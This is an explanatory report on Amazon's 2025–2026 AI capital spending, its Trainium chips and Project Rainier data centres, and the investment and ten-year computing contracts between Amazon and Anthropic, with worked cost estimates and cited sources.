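# Amazon's capital spending on AI and its supply of computing power to Anthropic

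## What Amazon spends and how Andy Jassy justifies it

Amazon is an American company that runs a large online store and, through its division Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud-computing business in the world. AWS rents out computing power, storage, databases and software, so its customers don't have to own and run the machines. In 2025, AWS brought in $128.7 billion of Amazon's $716.9 billion in sales, or about 18%, and $45.6 billion of its $80.0 billion in operating income, or 57% (Amazon, 2026).

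Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is one of AWS's biggest customers, and Amazon is a major shareholder in it. Anthropic buys computing power for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model for its users. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, occupies many chips for weeks or months and then stops, while inference continues for as long as people use the model. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that inference made up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

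Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets. Amazon's includes land, buildings, power equipment, servers and accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI models), along with warehouses, robots and satellites. Training a model uses up only part of what a year's capex buys. Suppose AWS buys $6 billion of servers that last six years, and a customer trains a model on all of them for three months. The run uses up one twenty-fourth of the servers' life, or $250 million of hardware. The price of the run would also include electricity, a share of the building and AWS's profit. The rest of the servers' life goes to other training runs, inference, and customers who have nothing to do with frontier models.

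### The spending year by year

Amazon bought $83.0 billion of property and equipment in 2024. Early in 2025 it said it planned to spend over $100 billion that year, and it later raised the figure. Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings* reported an increase from $118 billion to $125 billion that October. The actual total exceeded $125 billion.

Sources give Amazon's 2025 capital spending as either $128 billion or $131 billion because they use different lines from the same cash-flow statement. Amazon's purchases of property and equipment were $131.8 billion, the figure in Halverson's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy defends spending $200 billion in AI push*. Subtracting the $3.5 billion Amazon received from asset sales and incentives leaves $128.3 billion, the figure in D'Innocenzio (2026), *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Amazon's own forecasts appear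 to use the net measure. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* gave capex of $89.9 billion for the first nine months of 2025, and adding the fourth quarter's net purchases of $38.5 billion gives $128.4 billion, which matches the net total apart from rounding. Net spending was $77.7 billion in 2024, so it rose by about two thirds in a year.

In February 2026 Amazon said it planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year. Wall Street had expected about $160 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*. On the July call Jassy raised the figure to about $220 billion and blamed the price of memory, according to Statementdog's transcript, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. By his account, the extra $20 billion covers more expensive components and adds no capacity. In October he kept the $220 billion figure and forecast "meaningfully more in 2027", but gave no number.

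The share spent on things other than computing is hard to determine, because the total covers the whole company and Jassy has said only that most of it goes to AWS. Gerut (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, noted that AWS's property and equipment grew by $33 billion in the first quarter of 2026, from $190 billion to $223 billion, while Amazon as a whole spent $43.2 billion. The comparison is rough, since equipment can arrive before Amazon pays for it, but it supports Jassy's statement. It suggests that warehouses, robots and satellites take a minority of the $220 billion, which could still be tens of billions of dollars.

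### Where the cash comes from

Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus capex. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. Its net purchases were therefore 168.3 + 42.4 = $210.7 billion, which matches the sum of the quarterly figures. The table draws on Amazon's releases and on reports of its calls, including MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* and, for the latest quarter's capex, 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

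| Quarter | Capex, net ($bn) | Free cash flow, twelve months to date ($bn) | AWS revenue ($bn) | AWS growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 34.2 | 14.8 | 33.0 | 20.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 38.5 | 11.2 | 35.6 | 24% |
| Q1 2026 | 43.2 | 1.2 | 37.6 | 28% |
| Q2 2026 | 53.1 | −7.6 | 42.2 | 36.7% |
| Q3 2026 | 75.9 | −42.4 | 46.0 | 39.3% |

By the end of September, Amazon had spent $172.2 billion of the $220 billion forecast for the year. To match that forecast, it would have to cut capex from $75.9 billion in the third quarter to about $48 billion in the fourth. Either many payments happened to fall in the third quarter, or spending for the year will exceed $220 billion.

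Amazon's operations generate more cash than ever, so the shortfall comes entirely from the pace of investment. Amazon can cover it by borrowing or by drawing on its cash, which stood at $90.1 billion at the end of 2025. It raised $15.7 billion of long-term debt in 2025, nearly all of it in the last quarter, and has borrowed far more in 2026. In June it sold C$14 billion (about US$10 billion) of bonds, the largest sale ever in that currency according to *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale* (Stanciuc, 2026). An eight-part sale of at least $25 billion followed in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*). In September Amazon sold its first sterling bonds, worth £4.25 billion, or $5.76 billion (Sunil, 2026, *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale*).

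On December 2 Amazon announced the sale of another $13 billion of convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. EconoTimes' *Amazon Announces $13 Billion Convertible-Bond Sale for Debt, AI Infrastructure* (2026) listed the repayment of older debt among the uses, so not all of the $13 billion is new funding. Together the four sales come to about $54 billion, more than the shortfall for the twelve months to September. When an analyst asked in July how Amazon would fund the next few years, the finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, pointed to the debt already issued, said Amazon had many options, and declined to say more.

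### Jassy's case for spending it

Jassy has explained the spending on each earnings call of 2026 and, most fully, in Amazon's April letter to shareholders. His first reason is demand. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, expects to double its total by the end of 2027, and by his account sells capacity as fast as it installs it. In October he said that AWS was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year, and that customers were "gobbling it up". In July he expected AWS to fall short of demand in both 2026 and 2027. There is little reason to doubt the shortage, but it is weak evidence of demand in the 2030s, when the buildings Amazon is paying for now will still be fairly new.

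In the letter, Jassy cited customer commitments to justify the $200 billion plan, which he said Amazon had not settled on "on a hunch". Much of the AWS capacity that Amazon pays for in 2026 will start to earn money in 2027 and 2028, and he said customers had already committed to a substantial portion of it. The only example he named was OpenAI, which had committed over $100 billion. By July customers had reserved most of the capacity planned for 2027 and a good deal of that planned for 2028, and in October he said the largest deals reached into 2029. Most new AI contracts run for at least five years.

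Much of Jassy's case depends on timing. AWS pays for land, power, buildings and chips between 6 and 24 months before it can bill customers for them. In July, Jassy asked investors to treat buildings and servers separately. Spending on a data centre starts about two years before the first server goes in, and the building then lasts 30 years or more. AWS orders servers and networking equipment only a few months ahead, when it can see the demand, and recovers their cost in a little under three years on average. The equipment lasts at least five or six years, so each set should yield two or three years of surplus, and each building should house five or six sets without Amazon having to pay for it again. While AWS is growing very fast, its spending on new capacity far exceeds the income from existing capacity, so free cash flow falls even if every project is a good investment.

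The return depends heavily on how long the chips keep earning. Servers that cost $100 and bring in $33.33 at the end of each year, after running costs, break even after three years. Their annual return is about 24% if they earn for six years, 20% for five, 13% for four and zero for three. This calculation leaves out the cost of the building and assumes level income, which is generous if newer chips push down the rent on older ones. AWS's main protection is five-year contracts at fixed prices, which help only as long as the customer can pay.

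Jassy's final reason is that early leadership lasts. In the letter, he called the AI market a "land rush" and wrote that Amazon was "investing to be the meaningful leader". He argues that customers want to run inference close to their other applications and data, more of which are already in AWS than anywhere else. AI work also creates business for ordinary cloud services, because AI agents and some stages of training use conventional processors and storage. He cites AWS as a precedent because it also consumed cash in its early years. At a planning review in 2014, a senior Amazon leader questioned why the company was in the business.

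Jassy's forecast of where demand for AI will come from is the part of his case with the least evidence. He describes demand as a barbell, with AI laboratories buying enormous amounts of computing at one end and companies saving money on tasks such as customer service at the other. In the middle is the everyday production software of large businesses, most of which does not yet use AI heavily. He expects the middle to become the largest segment, and GeekWire quoted him in February as saying that the "lion's share of that demand is still yet to come". If he is right, the corporate data held on AWS should give it a large advantage. For now, though, much of the computing goes to a few laboratories that can spread their work over several clouds.

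### What AWS's results bear out

AWS's revenue growth rate roughly doubled in a year, from 20.2% to 39.3%, on an already large base, as we would expect if capacity had been the bottleneck, as Jassy said. AWS operating income also rose, from $11.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.8 billion a year later, and its operating margin rose from about 35% to 39%. Operating income is a better guide here than Amazon's net income, which swings with the value of its Anthropic shares.

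The backlog, which is contracted revenue for services AWS has not yet delivered, has grown faster than either. It stood at $200 billion in the third quarter of 2025 according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), at $244 billion by the end of that year, at $496 billion in June 2026 and at $578 billion in September. The last figure equals about three years of AWS revenue at the current rate, though Anthropic and OpenAI account for a large part of the backlog.

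The claims about demand and advance contracts are well supported, but returns on AI are harder to judge because most of AWS's revenue still comes from other services. In the second quarter of 2026, AWS's AI revenue was running at just over $25 billion a year, up from a rate of a little over $15 billion a quarter earlier, while AWS as a whole was running at $169 billion. AI revenue is growing much faster than the rest, but AWS could have a healthy margin overall and a thin one on AI. Jassy says that AI margins are following the path of the older cloud business and are somewhat ahead of it. Outsiders can't check this because Amazon reports profit for AWS as a single segment.

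### What worries investors

Amazon's shares fell by about 11% in after-hours trading when the company announced the $200 billion plan in February, and Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2026) put the loss of market value in the selloff at more than $450 billion. In October the shares fell by more than 7% after hours (Bishop, 2026, *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*). Both falls may also have had causes other than capital spending. Technology shares were already dropping in February, and in October Amazon missed forecasts for profit and for advertising (the latter noted in Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). In July, when Jassy raised the budget by $20 billion and AWS growth jumped to 37%, the shares rose by more than 9%. Investors seem willing to accept the spending in quarters when everything else goes well.

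Critics object most often to the effect on cash. Free cash flow (FCF) fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to minus $42.4 billion in the latest twelve months, and it may well fall further because capex is due to rise again in 2027. Jassy acknowledged the problem in April, when he wrote that Amazon would "endure short-term FCF headwinds" in return for a larger surplus later, and in October he told analysts that the company could afford the plan. He has not said when free cash flow will recover. In July he said that revenue would grow faster than capex "at some point".

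Investors also doubt the returns, and Jassy mostly responds by pointing to AWS's record. "This isn't some sort of quixotic top-line grab," he told analysts in February, meaning that Amazon was not buying revenue at the expense of profit. He acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because demand for the first cloud services grew gradually and Amazon could adjust as it went, whereas it is now committing the money within a few years. However, AWS can stop ordering servers at a few months' notice if customers fail to appear. It would then have half-empty buildings but would not have to buy the chips to fill them.

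Capital spending reduces Amazon's profits gradually, through depreciation. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over its expected life, so $100 billion of servers adds $17 billion to $20 billion a year to expenses for five or six years. Amazon's depreciation and amortisation came to $65.8 billion in 2025, half of what it spent on property and equipment that year. AWS's current margins therefore reflect only part of the cost of the build-out, and depreciation will keep rising even if capital spending levels off. Jassy said in October that AI margins were "rapidly improving" despite depreciation and expensive memory, though the largest depreciation charges are still to come.

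Whether AWS can absorb them depends on how fast it grows. Jassy now forecasts that AWS revenue will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that it will pass $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. His own plan depends on these forecasts, although the backlog gives some support to those for 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40% growth would take AWS from its current $184 billion a year to about $360 billion. Reaching $1 trillion from the current level would require growth of 18% a year for ten years, or 40% a year for five.

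## Trainium chips and the Project Rainier data centres

Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design group, develops the company's Trainium accelerators, which AWS rents out alongside Nvidia's. Anthropic was the first large outside user of Trainium, and Amazon built Project Rainier, a group of data centres, for it.

### Inside a Trainium2 chip

AWS began renting out Trainium2, the main chip at Rainier, in December 2024. *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, analyses the design. The chip has two pieces of silicon that do the computing, with eight cores between them, and four stacks of fast memory, which hold 96 gigabytes in total. Each core has a large unit for multiplying matrices, which does most of the computation in a language model, and smaller units for other operations. Separate circuits exchange data with other chips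 so that the cores can keep calculating.

To train a language model, the chips run text through it, measure the errors in its predictions, work out how to adjust its parameters (the numbers it learns), and repeat. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, so the first limit is computing speed. A Trainium2 can perform up to 1.3 petaflops, or 1.3 quadrillion operations a second, on 8-bit numbers. It performs about half as many on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise.

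Trainium2's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data travels from memory to the cores, is 2.9 terabytes a second. At that rate, the cores must perform about 230 operations on each byte to stay fully used in 16-bit arithmetic. If a calculation needs fewer, the cores wait for data, and a faster processor would not help. The figure was 300 to 560 for the rival chips that Patel and colleagues examined, so Trainium2 has more bandwidth relative to its computing speed. This suits inference, because a chip has to read much of the model again for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. It also suits reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores, because producing the attempts is inference.

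The links between chips matter because large models don't fit on a single chip. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters would fill the memory of about 20 Trainium2 chips, and training it would take several times more memory. Engineers therefore split each layer of the model among several chips, which have to swap partial results before the next layer can start. They also give different groups of chips different text and combine the groups' adjustments to the model after each step. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle for much of the time.

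### From a server to a cluster

A Trainium2 server contains 16 chips in a four-by-four grid. Amazon's NeuronLink network joins each chip to four neighbours, and chips at each edge of the grid connect to those at the opposite edge. Four servers make an UltraServer, in which NeuronLink also joins each chip to the chips in the same position in two of the other servers. The 64 chips work as one machine, which fills two racks and draws about 48 kilowatts. A cluster consists of many UltraServers connected by Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) network, which runs through switches and can link separate buildings.

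The further data travels, the slower the connection. According to Patel and colleagues, each chip can send 512 gigabytes a second to its neighbours in the server and 128 to the other servers in its UltraServer, but only 25 over EFA. Engineers therefore keep the constant exchanges within each layer inside an UltraServer and use EFA mainly to combine adjustments, which tolerates more delay. Because of the grid layout, a single failed chip puts all 64 out of use.

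Trainium3 can use switches in place of the grid, so any chip can send data to any other without passing it through neighbouring chips. In *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) attributed the change to the spread of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. These sub-networks may be on any chip in the group. The switched UltraServer comes in an air-cooled 64-chip version and a liquid-cooled 144-chip version.

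### Three generations beside Nvidia's

The figures for Trainium2 and Trainium3 come from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*. The Trainium4 figures are based on the multiples that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, announced in December 2026, as reported by Haranas (2026) in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*. Nvidia's computing speeds are the rack totals in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*, divided by the 72 chips in each rack.

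| Amazon chip | Available | Peak speed (petaflops) | Memory bandwidth | Most chips linked | Nvidia chip of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | December 2024 | 1.3 (8-bit) | 2.9 TB/s | 64 | GB200: 5 (8-bit), 8 TB/s, 72 linked |
| Trainium3 | December 2025 | 2.5 (8-bit or 4-bit) | 4.9 TB/s | 144 | GB300: 5 (8-bit), 15 (4-bit), 72 linked |
| Trainium4 | Second half of 2027 | about 25 (4-bit) | about 25 TB/s | 1,152 | Vera Rubin: about 2.5 times GB300's inference performance, 72 linked |

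Amazon makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. A full Trainium3 UltraServer matches an Nvidia GB300 rack on 8-bit arithmetic, at about 360 petaflops, but needs twice as many chips. On 4-bit arithmetic, which is common in inference, the Nvidia rack is three times as fast. At 16-bit arithmetic, Trainium3 is hardly faster than Trainium2, so training runs that rely on 16-bit arithmetic gain mainly from the newer chip's better memory and links.

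Amazon expects a much larger improvement from Trainium4. It originally aimed for six times Trainium3's computing performance and four times its memory bandwidth, and has since raised those targets to ten and five times. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) attributed part of the increase to AI agents, which ran hundreds of experiments on the chip's circuits and made an important circuit 30% more efficient. Garman also said Trainium4 would be twice as power-efficient. If that refers to the same arithmetic, a chip with ten times the performance would draw about five times the power. Nvidia's Vera Rubin reached AWS in December 2026, well before Trainium4 is due.

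For inference, Amazon has added Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a new chip that has its memory on the same silicon as its processors. Trainium3 processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of computation, and the new chip generates the answer, which depends on quick access to memory. According to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances* (Dotson, 2026), Amazon's Ergo model generates 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. AWS offers Trainium3SR only in a limited preview for now.

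### Cost and software

Amazon promotes Trainium mainly on price. AWS claimed in *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Instances and Trn2 UltraServers for AI/ML training and inference* that Trn2 offered 30–40% better price-performance than its Nvidia servers of the time. Price-performance is the work a customer gets per dollar of rent, so the same job would cost 23–29% less. However, AWS sets both rents and could produce such a gap by accepting a lower margin on Trainium. Amazon later gave a best-case figure, writing that Anthropic and other customers were cutting their training and inference costs by "up to 50%".

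SemiAnalysis avoids the problem of rents by comparing total cost of ownership, the cost of buying and running the hardware. In *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that Nvidia's GB200 delivered training computation more cheaply than Trainium2, but that Trainium2 was highly competitive on the cost of memory bandwidth and of generating tokens.

Trainium3 has done better. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) replayed real sessions of AI coding agents on several companies' accelerators and measured performance per dollar of ownership cost. Trainium3 beat every other accelerator tested except Vera Rubin, both when set up for fast responses and when set up for a high volume of work, though its delay before the first token could still improve. This is good evidence that Trainium3 is cheap for inference, but it doesn't establish how cheap it is for training.

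Training requires more of the software, because researchers keep changing the design of their models. Most of them use PyTorch, a programming toolkit, on top of Nvidia's CUDA software. To move to Trainium, they used to have to rewrite their training code to run in a different way. With AWS's new software, they should in theory need to change little more than the name of the device. Chen and Patel (2026) report in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that they used it for a couple of weeks and liked it, but ran into bugs and found it nowhere near as mature as CUDA.

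Using the chips efficiently takes specialist engineers. According to AWS figures reported by Patel and colleagues in 2025, standard PyTorch code used 43% of Trainium3's peak 16-bit speed when training conventional models and 20–30% when training mixture-of-experts models. Code hand-written for the chip reached about 60% and 40%, respectively. Anthropic employs engineers who can write such code, down to the chip's basic instructions. A customer without such engineers may lose much of what it saves on hardware.

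Anthropic's engineers have also influenced the chips' design. Ontiveros and colleagues described Anthropic as heavily involved and thought Trainium2 was becoming almost a custom chip for it. Anthropic's plans relied heavily on reinforcement learning, for which cheap memory bandwidth mattered more than raw computing speed. Most Trainium2 production also went into 64-chip UltraServers because Anthropic's models needed the larger groups of chips. Anthropic's influence may have disadvantaged other users. Trainium3's software at first presented each chip as at least four separate devices, which gave expert programmers finer control but made small experiments harder. According to Patel and colleagues, the simpler option was a low priority for Anthropic and for Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models.

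Amazon now plans to sell the chips as well as rent them out. Jassy said on the October 2026 earnings call that sales of Trainium3 outside AWS would begin in 2027 (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*). Xie, Ahmad and Chu think Amazon can undercut rivals that charge large markups. A sale would also bring in cash at once, whereas AWS takes almost three years to recover the cost of a server through rent. But while AWS is short of capacity, every chip Amazon sells is one AWS can't install.

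### How Amazon built Project Rainier

Amazon announced Project Rainier in December 2024. Its largest site is near New Carlisle, Indiana, where work on the land had begun in February 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, Amazon had already put up seven buildings there and was installing 400,000 Trainium2 chips. Amazon declared the project fully operational in October 2025, about 20 months after that work began.

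Amazon built the Indiana site quickly, partly because it reused an old design. The buildings are nearly identical to those on a 2021 AWS campus in Virginia and use outside air for cooling, so Amazon did not need to design a liquid-cooling system. Amazon says the site uses no water for cooling from October to March and uses it for only a few hours on an average day during the rest of the year.

The research group Epoch AI has tracked the campus since the land was cleared. The table gives the group's estimates from *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The power figures cover the computing equipment but not the cooling. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

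| Date | Buildings in operation | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Cost ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 | 300,000 | 15.1 |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 | 471,000 | 23.7 |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 | 686,000 | 34.5 |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 39.3 |
| March 2028 (projected) | 32 | 1,925 | 1,746,000 | 72.9 |

The $39.3 billion cost covers the whole site, including chips, and Amazon has paid it over several years, so it only partly overlaps with the $220 billion that Amazon expects to spend in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025) gave a lower figure for the first seven buildings than Epoch's $15.1 billion, but it didn't include a breakdown, and its figure may leave out some of the equipment.

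Epoch expects 14 more buildings, with Trainium3 chips, to be running by March 2028. That date is uncertain because Epoch counts forward from foundations that it dates to May 2026, but describes the same land as bare in its note on a satellite image from June. Even at its projected size, the campus could supply only part of the capacity in Anthropic's agreement with Amazon, which covers up to 5 GW.

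### How Epoch arrives at its figures

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Epoch uses models to estimate power, computing capacity and cost from satellite images, permits and company statements. The images show when each building gets its roof, backup generators and air vents. As a rule of thumb, Epoch assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete, or later if equipment outside looks unfinished. Permits help establish how much power the buildings can use. For the planned buildings, Epoch relies on an air-quality permit from May 2026. It then estimates how many chips that power could run and what the site would cost.

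Other evidence supports Epoch's estimates. Garman said in October 2025 that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, close to the roughly 460,000 implied by Epoch's estimate for the first seven buildings. The October 2026 estimate equals about 1.25 million Trainium2 chips. At 750 watts per chip, the figure for an UltraServer, they would draw about 940 MW, which leaves a plausible 100 MW for networking and other equipment.

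Satellite images can't show what is happening inside the buildings, though. Epoch counts the first seven as operating in June 2025, but in September Ontiveros and colleagues thought that Amazon's new Trainium sites were not yet earning meaningful revenue, partly because of problems with assembling the systems. Epoch also used the rule of thumb for its latest addition, buildings 17 and 18, because its most recent image, from June 2026, shows them unfinished. It assumes Trainium2 chips throughout, whereas Patel and colleagues expected in 2024 that the campus would also house ordinary servers and Nvidia chips. If it does, it has fewer Trainium chips than Epoch estimates.

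### How many chips, and what they were doing

In October 2025, some reports gave Project Rainier 500,000 chips and others a million. The lower figure was for the chips in Indiana. The higher figure was for all the chips running Claude, which Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, placed in Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi. Amazon's announcement was inconsistent. According to its summary, Claude was already running on more than a million chips, but according to the main text, this was expected by the end of the year. SiliconANGLE applied the higher figure to the Indiana campus alone, but Epoch estimates that the campus had only about 720,000 chips at the end of 2025 and passed a million in March 2026.

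Albergotti reported that most of the million chips were doing inference. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused the runs during the day, when demand for inference rose. The total number of chips therefore gives little indication of how large Anthropic's training runs were. The 1,300 exaflops that Amazon engineer Ron Diamant quoted for Rainier has the same limitation, because it is each chip's peak 8-bit speed of 1.3 petaflops multiplied by a million.

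### An illustration: one training run on the whole site

Suppose Anthropic used all of New Carlisle to train one model for 90 days. No such run is known to have taken place. Epoch puts the site's peak speed at 1.62 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second. If the run achieved 40% of that, it would perform:

1.62 × 10²¹ × 0.40 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ operations

The site cost $39.3 billion to build and equip, or $7.9 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. The run's share would be about $1.9 billion, or about 5% of the total.

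The $1.9 billion leaves out energy, staff, failed experiments and AWS's profit. The computing equipment would use about 2.2 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $110 million at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour. The calculation overstates the cost of the buildings by writing them off over five years, although they should last for decades. The 40% utilisation assumption is optimistic, because AWS's utilisation figures are for 16-bit arithmetic. A run entirely in 16-bit would perform about half as many operations for the same money.

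Using the whole site for one run would also be technically difficult. In 2024 Patel and colleagues expected Anthropic to struggle to combine results from 400,000 chips over EFA, and New Carlisle now has about three times as many.

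## The investment and computing contracts between Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon and Anthropic pay each other under several contracts. Amazon lends Anthropic money and buys its shares, Anthropic rents computing power from AWS, and AWS sells Claude to its customers for a fee. In April 2026 the companies enlarged the investment and the computing contract and tied part of Amazon's future funding to the capacity AWS delivers.

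### Amazon's investment

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023 through convertible notes, which are loans that it could exchange for shares at a price set in advance. It had invested $8 billion this way by the end of 2025. In April 2026 it bought another $5 billion of non-voting preferred shares. The deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Investors had accepted a valuation of $380 billion in February, and some had since offered to invest at more than $800 billion. The companies announced the share purchase and the computing contract together, so Anthropic may have accepted the low price as part of its payment for the computing capacity.

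They also announced that Amazon might invest up to $20 billion more. At the time, Amazon said only that this depended on "certain commercial milestones". According to its quarterly reports, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), the $20 billion is a financing facility, and Amazon had an option to use $5 billion of it to join Anthropic's later funding rounds. Amazon did so in May, when Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. That payment brought Amazon's total investment to $18 billion and left $15 billion in the facility.

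| Date | Amount ($bn) | What Amazon received |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 8 | Convertible notes |
| April 2026 | 5 | Non-voting preferred shares |
| May 2026 | 5 | Non-voting preferred shares, paid for out of the $20 billion facility |
| Until May 2029 | up to 15 | Shares, or interest-free notes above an ownership limit |

Anthropic can draw the remaining $15 billion in steps of $5 billion. According to Amazon's own report, each step opens when Amazon reaches a target for delivering capacity, so the money becomes available just as Anthropic's bills from AWS rise. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, instead described the targets as Anthropic's to meet. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had blacked out the size of the targets in the contracts it filed with the US Securities and Exchange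 Commission. Now that Anthropic is listed, Amazon is due shares for what Anthropic draws, up to a limit on Amazon's ownership. Amazon reached that limit at the listing, so it will receive interest-free notes instead unless it waives the limit or room opens up under it. Anthropic's right to draw the money expires 30 months after the listing.

### The ten-year computing agreement

Under the April agreement, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years and secured up to 5 GW of capacity for training and running Claude. The agreement covers Graviton, Amazon's line of conventional processors, and Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, with an option on later Trainium generations. The companies expected nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to be running by the end of 2026. Some of the new capacity is for inference in Asia and Europe.

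Anthropic gave a firmer figure in the prospectus for its share listing. It must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less, it pays Amazon the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to put the breach right.

Anthropic's minimum payments to AWS total $110 billion over ten years, an average of $11 billion a year. *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* (Liverance, 2026) puts the yearly figure at 6% of AWS's $184 billion run rate. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the ten-year total at 19% of AWS's $578 billion backlog. The second percentage is larger because the backlog consists largely of contracts shorter than Anthropic's. Neither percentage measures Anthropic's current payments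 to AWS, which could be well above the minimum.

The contract gives Amazon a right to payment, but the cash arrives over many years. Sean points out that a commitment of this kind becomes revenue only as the cloud company builds the capacity and hands it over. Amazon also depends on Anthropic having the money, which it should for the next year. At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it owed all its computing and infrastructure suppliers a total of $69.8 billion over the following twelve months. Payment in the later years of the contract depends on how well Claude sells in the 2030s.

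### What 5 gigawatts would cost Amazon

New Carlisle cost about $38 billion per gigawatt by Epoch's estimate. At that price, Amazon would have to spend about $190 billion to build 5 GW:

5 GW × $38 billion per GW = $190 billion

The $110 billion minimum is 58% of this. Over ten years it would also have to cover electricity, staff and replacing the servers at least once, so Amazon can't expect to recover the cost of 5 GW from the minimum alone.

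Anthropic can take up to 5 GW and must pay at least $110 billion, so the minimum payment doesn't need to cover the full capacity. If we write off the cost of New Carlisle over five years, as in the earlier illustration of a training run, each gigawatt costs about $7.6 billion a year. The minimum payment of $11 billion a year would then cover building and equipping about 1.5 GW, before electricity and AWS's profit. This is somewhat more than the capacity the companies expected by the end of 2026. If Anthropic took the full 5 GW, the cost by the same method would be $38 billion a year, and Anthropic would have to pay at least that much for AWS to make money.

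Amazon therefore has a guarantee for roughly the first part of the build-out and takes the risk on the rest. It can limit that risk by building in stages and, as long as AWS is short of capacity, by renting to other customers what Anthropic doesn't want.

The $190 billion is a rough figure, partly because the sources may measure power differently. Epoch counts only the power for computing equipment at New Carlisle, while the 5 GW in the agreement may include cooling and other overheads. If overheads added 20% to the equipment's power, about 4.2 GW would be left for the equipment, which would cost about $158 billion. The cost per gigawatt will also change with newer chips and memory prices.

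### What Amazon owns

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. After the listing, Amazon held 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the company, worth $161 billion at that price. These are non-voting Class N shares, which Anthropic issues mainly to its business partners. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon has said it is keeping its shares.

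Amazon also still holds convertible notes, the most profitable part of its investment. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), before the listing Amazon held notes with a face value of $6.2 billion, convertible into 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. Because the number of shares is fixed, Amazon gets the full benefit of any rise in their price. At $83 a share, they were worth $152.8 billion, almost 25 times the notes' face value.

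Amazon converted only about a sixth of these notes at the listing because its contract with Anthropic limits its ownership to 12%. Converting the rest would give Amazon another 1.55 billion shares, worth about $128 billion at the offer price, and raise its stake to 23.6%. The remaining notes convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the limit, which happens when Anthropic issues more shares or Amazon sells some. Amazon may waive the limit but chose not to for the listing.

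Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the 13.2 billion now outstanding. The contract's 12% limit probably applies to a larger total that includes, for instance, shares that Anthropic has promised to employees. If Amazon converted notes until it reached the limit, that total must be about 16.1 billion shares.

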